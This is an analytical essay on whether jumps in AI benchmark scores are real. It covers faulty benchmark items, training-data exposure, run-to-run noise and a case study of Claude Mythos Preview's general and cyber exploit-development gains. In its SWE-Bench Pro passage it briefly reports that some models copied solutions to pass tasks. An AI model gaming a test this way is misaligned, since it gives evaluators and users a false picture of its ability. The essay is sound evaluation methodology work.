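FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its research-level part. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that early human reviews had suggested about one problem in 20 needed correcting. An AI-assisted review then found many more. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of all problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

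Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that models ranked in a similar order on the new version but scored higher across the board. Digital Applied, drawing partly on secondary leaderboards, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. Joining the two versions into one trend would show a gain of about 37 points for a model that hadn't changed.

Errors can account for most of that gain. Nineteen of the original 50 problems were faulty. If models could not earn points on any of those 19, a model that solves 72.5% of the sound problems would have scored about 45% on the original set. The remaining ten-point gap is not much larger than chance could produce in a single run on so few problems.

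Before the correction, the same errors made progress look smaller. If the test rejects the right answer on 38% of problems, a model whose true score rises from 40% to 90% appears to go from about 25% to 56%. Switching to the corrected version then creates a false jump, because scores rise even if the model hasn't changed.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, had a similar fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description did not mention, such as a particular function name, and others checked for extra features that were not part of the description.

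Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, so a model that fixed every bug correctly but could not guess the hidden requirements would score around 84%. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. Some of that slowdown came from this ceiling rather than a plateau in coding ability, because a real jump would have had little room to appear in the scores.

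OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

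The flaws in this benchmark can lower or raise scores. Overly strict tests reject good solutions, as on SWE-bench Verified, but the engineers also marked 9.4% of the benchmark as having tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. If every broken task rejected every answer, no model could score above 70%. A score of 80.3% therefore requires passing at least a third of the broken tasks, through weak tests, lucky guesses or answers the model had found. The rise to 80.3% is too large for these faults to explain completely, though its exact size is unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions.

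### Questions seen in training

A model may also have seen the test questions, or their answers, during training. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public software projects that AI developers use as training data. To test for exposure, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve without inside knowledge.

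Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the benchmark's entire gain over the previous six months. Exposure can therefore create a false jump, and can make one company's model look better than a rival's that was trained on different data. Rerunning the same questions would not reveal this, because the same exposure would raise the score again.

Measuring the effect requires unseen questions of similar difficulty. FrontierMath allows this comparison because OpenAI, which funded it, has access to some of its problems, while Epoch AI withholds the rest. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

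The Tier 4 score was lower on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had (7 of 28) than on the others (11 of 20), the opposite of what exposure would produce. An exact test gives this gap a p-value of about 0.07, so it is probably due to luck or a difference in difficulty. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the others. The results are mild evidence against a large benefit from access, but they can't exclude a small one, since the standard error of the Tier 4 comparison is about 14 points.

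Rebuilding a benchmark from fresh material can produce a much larger difference. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, but 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The rebuilt version may also be harder, so familiarity accounts for at most 61 points of the difference, and possibly far fewer.

### Luck on 43 problems

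A model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, which adds noise to scores on small tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, which solved six problems in each. It solved eight different problems in total, but only four of them both times. The other four changed result even though the model was the same. One run used OpenAI's web app and the other used Epoch's own harness, which may account for some of the difference.

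How many more problems a new model must solve before the gain exceeds luck depends on how many problems are uncertain for both models. The table assumes 43 problems and two models that are truly equally good, and gives the smallest gain that luck produces at most 5% of the time. In the middle column, every problem is a coin flip for both models. In the last column, only 15 are coin flips, and the other 28 always turn out the same way.

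| Runs per model | All 43 problems uncertain | 15 problems uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 problems (21 points) | 5 problems (12 points) |
| 4 | 4 problems on average | 2.5 problems on average |
| 16 | 2 problems on average | 1.2 problems on average |

Averaging four runs halves the noise. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro on the corrected Tier 4 by 88% to 78%. That is 36 problems to 32 out of 41, because two of the 43 problems are public and don't count towards the scores. With one run per model, a four-problem lead would be within the range of luck in both columns.

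More runs give a better estimate of how well a model does on these 43 problems, but they don't reduce the luck in which problems the set contains, and the aim is usually to learn about mathematics more widely. One check is to list the problems on which the two models consistently differ. If neither model is better in general, each such problem is equally likely to favour either one, so the new model would gain five problems and lose none by chance 1 time in 32 (3%). If it also loses two problems that the old model solved, it needs nine gains for the evidence to be as strong.

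Failed connections can lower a score as much as bad luck can. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that xAI's Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem in 48, in a run where technical errors interrupted eight problems. A later model tested over a better connection could solve several more problems without being better at mathematics.

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, so the standard error of a score near 50% is under 2 percentage points, and chance has little effect on the score. But 30% of the tasks are broken, and repeating the test would not correct the error they cause.

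In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, or 40 of 41 problems. A later model can gain at most one problem, so the test can't show another jump in mathematics.

### Checks before calling a score a jump

The most useful habit is to rerun the previous model whenever anything about the test changes. If a benchmark moves to a new harness or corrects its questions, the old model's score on the new version is the baseline, and the trend should no longer include its score on the old version. Reruns can be expensive, and one full run of Astra at maximum effort on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness cost $26,098, so a benchmark's maintainers may have to limit reruns to two or three earlier models.

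Repeat measurements also need the same limit on how much text a model can read and write, which published scores often leave out. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised this limit tenfold for FrontierMath because models were increasingly reaching it. It reran a selection of recent strong models, so their scores can be compared fairly with each other. A trend that still included older scores from the lower limit would bend upwards at that date. Reasoning effort should be recorded too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on that setting, and it did better with reasoning off than on "low".

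On a test with fewer than about 100 questions, an analyst should run both models at least four times and publish the results for each question, so readers can count gains and losses. If a model has cheated, it is better to close the loophole and repeat the task, as Cursor did. If that is impossible, the analyst can report the score under each scoring rule and call the result a jump only if it is one under every rule.

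Unseen questions are the hardest condition to meet, since a benchmark starts to leak as soon as people use it. Private sets and held-out portions that no developer has seen both help. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes another approach, a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems associated with Paul Erdős that were all unsolved as of August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. A model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist, though it may take a very strong model to score above zero.

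## Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best earlier model. Anthropic decided against a general release because of the model's abilities, above all in cybersecurity, and instead gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. Four weeks later, in the blog post *How good is Mythos?*, an analyst compared the model with other companies' public systems and estimated that its general ability was only one or two months ahead of trend.

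Both descriptions rest on measurements, so they probably differ in what was measured and which trend it was compared with. To compare them, we need to know how many domains improved, how large the gains were relative to earlier surprises, who measured them, and whether they persisted in later models.

### Anthropic's own index

The system card introduced the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and to hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have results on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so AECI scores are not comparable with ECI scores. Anthropic scored each model at its best reasoning setting and kept only those of its own models that had set a new company record.

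Anthropic then fitted a trend line with one breakpoint, placing the breakpoint in turn at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope ratio, which is the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it, ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the index rose 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 after. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the index rose 15.7 points a year before it and 67.4 after.

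The highest ratio depends on one score and one date. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, so the line after it covers two months and one new model. If Anthropic had announced an identical model two months later, that line would have been about half as steep. The lowest ratio is just under 2, the threshold Ho and colleagues used for an acceleration, and the highest is above 4.

The distance between the new score and the old trend is a steadier measure because it doesn't depend on a breakpoint. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted one straight line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years).

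Five months is a large miss if the old trend was as regular as Anthropic describes. Forecasts from the public ECI's trend are usually off by about 1.4 points, so a 5.8-point miss would be a surprise of about 4. But eight earlier models are too few to show that such misses are rare. Even if Mythos Preview had the largest surprise of the nine models, the rank test would give a p-value of 1/9, or about 0.11.

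### How well the bend survives checks

Mythos Preview scored 158.9 in the June 2026 version of the AECI. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and 95% of the refits gave a score between 156.2 and 162.8. That whole range is above the old trend, which stood at about 153.1.

The range is probably too narrow, because random samples of 80% of the benchmarks have most of their benchmarks in common. If a score were a simple average, the variance between such samples would be only 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25 times the variance from choosing these benchmarks instead of similar ones, so the standard deviation would be half as large as it should be. Doubling the width of the range puts its lower end at about 153.5, very close to the old line.

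In a check similar to the placebo dates described earlier, Anthropic refitted the index as of each earlier release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend. The system card describes this check but gives no figures from it. Anthropic also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models. It found an upward bend at Mythos Preview but acknowledges that the size of the bend "varies significantly" when the data or the method changes.

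Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. It used the benchmarks it tracks regularly, and a different reasonable selection could favour the model's strengths or its weaknesses. Most of the benchmarks it used are also too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes the model's score less certain.

Changing a test's setup can affect scores as much as changing the model. One of Anthropic's automated research tasks measures how much a model can speed up a piece of code. On the standard harness, Mythos Preview reached 399 times the original speed and Opus 4.6 reached 190 times, but Opus 4.6 had reached 427 times with an experimental harness. In another task, speeding up the training of a small language model, Anthropic had let the processor type vary between runs. When it reran the test in June with the same processor type for every run, Mythos Preview's speedup rose from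 52 to 61 times.

These tasks and the AECI are good evidence that Anthropic's models improved faster than usual, but weak evidence that the improvement was broad, because coding alone can raise a composite index.

### Why Anthropic denies that AI caused the bend

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it describes roughly as two years of progress compressed into one. An upward bend in the AECI could be a sign of such a speedup, so the system card gives four reasons for thinking it wasn't.

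Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they reported no significant help from the models of the time. These interviews are Anthropic's most direct evidence, but the public can't check them because Anthropic keeps the details of the advances secret, though it gave outside reviewers more information.

It also points out that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building the model, so any AI help came from earlier models. This is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but earlier models could still have contributed to it.

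The third reason concerns productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic thinks that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, because research also needs computing power. If the pace grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, and a fortyfold uplift doubles it, then a fourfold uplift speeds it up by only about 1.3 times.

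Staff made several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller or different than first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

What caused the bend is a separate question from how many skills improved, but the cause affects what to expect from later models. A human research advance or a larger model can raise many skills together, but the gain happens only once. Later models should then keep that gain and improve at roughly the old rate. If AI had started to speed up its own development, later models should pull further and further from the old trend.

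### The public index

The AECI trend contains only Anthropic's models, so if Anthropic had fallen behind its rivals, it could break the trend by catching up with them. Comparing Mythos Preview with the whole industry requires the public ECI, where it had no official score when *How good is Mythos?* appeared.

The analyst estimated a score for Mythos Preview using Epoch AI's published code and the benchmarks that both Epoch and Anthropic had used. The result was 160.4, about one month ahead of trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing SWE-bench Verified, the flawed bug-fixing benchmark, with SWE-Bench Pro and adding a few others gave 161.5, which is two months ahead, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5 months. Converting the AECI score directly gave 161. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is sceptical of claims that AI progress is exploding, made a similar conversion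 with the help of a Claude model and also found a less impressive jump, though one of his converted scores appears not to match the public value.

At the ECI's recent pace of about 15 points a year, a one-month lead is 1.25 points and a two-month lead is 2.5. These leads are 0.9 and 1.8 times the usual forecast error of 1.4 points, so neither passes a cut-off of 2. On these estimates, Mythos Preview was 5 to 6.5 points above Opus 4.6 but only 2 to 3 points above GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later the same month.

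The leads on single benchmarks were uneven.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 10 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level academic questions | 1.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without web search | Expert-level academic questions | 1.2 |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known software flaws | About 0 |
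| CTI-REALM | Writing rules that detect attacks | About 0 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | About 0 |

The median lead is 1.2 months, and both large leads are in software engineering. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a varied set of command-line tasks (82.7% against 82%), and GPT-5.5 Pro scored higher on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web (90.1% against 86.9%).

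The largest lead, on SWE-bench Verified, is also the least reliable. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty ones would score about 84%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it passed more than 60% of the tasks that OpenAI had found faulty. Anthropic concluded that memorised answers were not the main reason for the improvement, but the analyst doubts this.

The 77.8% score on SWE-Bench Pro has a similar problem, since many of its tasks are broken too. Anthropic used an AI judge to estimate how likely it was that the model had memorised each solution. By the analyst's reading of Anthropic's chart, the median probability was 42% on SWE-Bench Pro and 35% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro was supposed to be the cleaner benchmark, so either it had leaked more or the judge was unreliable. Removing it lowers the estimated ECI score by 0.9 points, about a third of the two-month lead.

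The analyst also warned that the dates were not comparable. The ECI trend uses each model's general release date, but Mythos Preview was not available to the public, so its announcement date is used instead. This makes it look further ahead than a model that a company tested privately for weeks before launch.

### A seven-month lead in cybersecurity

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) looks at cybersecurity separately, adapting Epoch's index to about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Most of these measure exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

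*How good is Mythos?* had pooled several cyber tests a month earlier and reached a very different result. Its median estimates were 0.75 months ahead of trend for Mythos Preview and 1.36 months for GPT-5.5. Even the 90th percentile estimate for Mythos Preview was only 2.6 months ahead.

Part of the gap arises because two versions of the model share a name. Some of the first published results came from an early checkpoint, a copy of the model that Anthropic saved during development. Project Glasswing partners received a much stronger version in April. Epoch AI found that the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, so people who saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were right about the version they had seen.

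Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much the version mattered. AISI runs simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to complete a long sequence of steps. In results available in early May, Mythos Preview had completed one range, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10. No model had completed a harder range called Cooling Tower. AISI later tested the April version, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

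Saturated benchmarks explain more of the difference. The analyst treated CyberGym as the strongest evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch suspects that CyberGym scores are near their real ceiling, partly because some task descriptions are too vague. Anthropic has since dropped the benchmark because it is saturated.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview can look close or far apart, depending on the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that it scored 78.8% on CyberGym, only 4 points below Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for up to 16 capabilities and leaves plenty of room for higher scores, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.5 and Mythos Preview averaged 9.9.

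A score based on many attempts can also depend on only a few test items. Anthropic ran an evaluation of 250 attempts on flaws, since fixed by Mozilla, in an old version of the Firefox browser. Nearly every success by Mythos Preview used the same two flaws, regardless of which flaw it started from, so the score depended mostly on those two. When Anthropic repeated the test without them, Mythos Preview still did much better than earlier models.

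### The domain came after the result

Epoch built its cyber index after Anthropic announced striking results in cybersecurity. If mathematics or biology had stood out instead, people would have wanted an index for that domain. An estimate of 7 months with an interval of 3 to 13 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002, if errors below the estimate are roughly normal. Allowing for ten domains that might have attracted the same attention raises the p-value to about 0.02.

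The jump still stands out after this correction, but the calculation favors finding one because the interval measures the uncertainty in the estimate for Mythos Preview, not how far ordinary releases stray from the cyber trend. The trend begins only in early 2025, so there are few earlier releases to use as placebos. GPT-5.5, released the same month, was also ahead of the trend, which suggests that the trend was already steepening at more than one company.

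The benchmarks also have a selection problem. Much of the lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench, a test of financial software. ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out after the announcement. They show differences that saturated tests can't, but people designed them once exploit development had become the skill to measure.

AISI's tests are better evidence because the developer did not choose them. The institute also has short security puzzles at several difficulty levels. The analyst found Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 about two months ahead of trend on these puzzles, although both could have been exactly on trend. AISI's May analysis, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, likewise puts 2026 progress on its cyber tasks above the earlier trend.

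METR's time horizon estimate did little to show whether Mythos Preview was on trend or far ahead of it. METR estimated that an early version had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. Two months earlier, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. At the ordinary pace of one doubling every four months, that would have grown to about 17 hours, which is consistent with METR's result.

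Another outside group gave an early snapshot of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers considered this a significant step up, but it was a single task, and they noted that its clear scoring may make it unusually easy to automate.

### Counting real vulnerabilities

Companies that used Mythos Preview to check their own software provide evidence from outside the benchmarks. Epoch counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities that 21 organisations reported each month. The number was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. These counts may still rise, because organisations often record a vulnerability some time after finding it.

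That spike is more visible than any benchmark jump in this case, but it does not show how much better the model was. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. If finding flaws depends largely on how much code a model can search, spending several times more would raise the count even with an older model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that AI models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but it was describing OpenAI's models as well as Mythos Preview.

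There is also evidence that earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ran Mythos Preview on their code and got one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools.

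The curl result, like a score on a saturated benchmark, is weak evidence against a jump. Curl is one of the most heavily audited codebases in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. If few flaws were left, even a much better model could not have found many more. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies in fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws matter, which would still save people a lot of work.

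A fairer comparison would give the old and new models the same code and the same budget. Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test comes close to this. Models search about 830 entry points in open-source software without hints, and earn credit for finding a flaw and for how far they can exploit it. Opus 4.8 earned some credit on 38.5% of them, and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on about 80%. This suggests a real gain in finding flaws, although the score also partly reflects exploitation and no outside group has repeated the test.

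### What happened to later models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. The concession in the headline of Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) refers to a chart in Anthropic's announcement. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 AECI point above the old trend line, a gap that Anthropic considers within the line's usual error. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its extra size, and notes that Anthropic had probably waited longer than usual before evaluating it.

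The table tracks the AECI through later system cards, including Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reported the distance from the old line for the first two models. The other distances come from extending that line at 13.6 points a year.

| Model | Date in 2026 | AECI | Points above the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 158.9 | 5.8 |
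| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 154.1 | 1.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 155.5 | About 1 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 | About 6 |
| Opus 5 | Late July | 162.1 | About 5 |

Anthropic refits the index for every release, so scores from different system cards are not exactly comparable. The Opus 4.8 score is also less certain than most because it comes from 11 evaluations, compared with 25 at earlier launches. Mythos Preview scored 158.3 on that smaller set.

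Mythos 5 is the best test of whether progress had permanently sped up. It came out nine weeks after Mythos Preview and scored 2.4 points higher. At the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year, nine weeks of progress would add 2.3 points. Anthropic interprets this as a one-time upward shift in the old trend line, with no further acceleration.

The match is close, but it doesn't rule out a modest acceleration. If the frontier had continued at 28.8 points a year, the slope after the Opus 4.5 breakpoint, Mythos 5 would have scored about 163.9, which is inside its interval of 157.3 to 165.4. At 67.4 points a year, it would have scored about 170.5, far outside the interval. At the slower rate, the frontier would have reached 167.4 by late July, just above the interval for Opus 5, which scored 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3).

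The general release of Fable 5 on 9 June also answers the objection about dates, at least for Anthropic's own trend. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with additional safeguards. It was publicly available and nearly 6 points above the old line, so the lead was not just due to an early announcement. On the public ECI, however, the line through the record-setting reasoning models was at about 162 in June, close to Fable 5's record-setting score. That line was fitted to a set of models that includes Fable 5, which pulls it slightly towards Fable 5's score.

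Opus 5 gained 6.6 points over Opus 4.8 in about eight weeks, which would have taken almost six months at the old rate. Anthropic notes in the Opus 5 system card that this was the first Opus-class model to score above the trend. It does not read this as another change of slope, because Opus 5 was level with Mythos 5, but it calls the picture "not conclusive". A smaller class of model catching up after three months would fit a one-off advance that spread from Mythos to the rest of the range, though repeated advances of this kind would eventually amount to a faster trend.

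### How much of the cyber jump was general

Opus 5 also helps separate a general gain from one specific to cybersecurity. It has almost the same AECI score as Mythos 5, and Anthropic reports that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. If general ability explained the whole jump in cybersecurity, the two models should be about equally good at cybersecurity tasks.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap that Opus 5 closed |
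|---|---|---|---|---|
| AECI | 155.5 | 162.1 | 161.3 | All |
| OSS-Fuzz, entry points with some credit | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| ExploitBench, average out of 16 | 5.6 | 10.1 | 10.8 | 87% |
| Firefox test, full successes | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, multi-stage scenarios | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Much of the cyber ability seems to have come from the general gain, especially on OSS-Fuzz and ExploitBench. On the Firefox test and the multi-stage scenarios, models with the same general score still differ greatly, and that difference looks like a narrow jump.

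AISI's tests show a smaller difference. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, which AISI described as comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is still the only model to have completed Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If an equally good model also made ten attempts, Mythos Preview would lead it by three successes to none by chance about one time in ten.

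The evidence therefore favours a one-off rise in the general ability of Anthropic's models, with a larger jump in exploit development on top. The general rise put Mythos Preview about five months ahead of the company's own trend, but only one or two months ahead of the industry's, which is within the normal range of variation. Epoch estimates the jump in exploit development at about seven months, and AISI's results also support a sizeable gain. The claim that Mythos Preview began a lasting acceleration has the weakest support, because the next Mythos model improved on it at the old rate.

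Newer scores could change that last judgement. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was further above the public ECI's trend than any estimate put Mythos Preview. Epoch had just changed its method, so the first step is to rescore Mythos 5 and Opus 5 with the new method and see how much of the gap remains.
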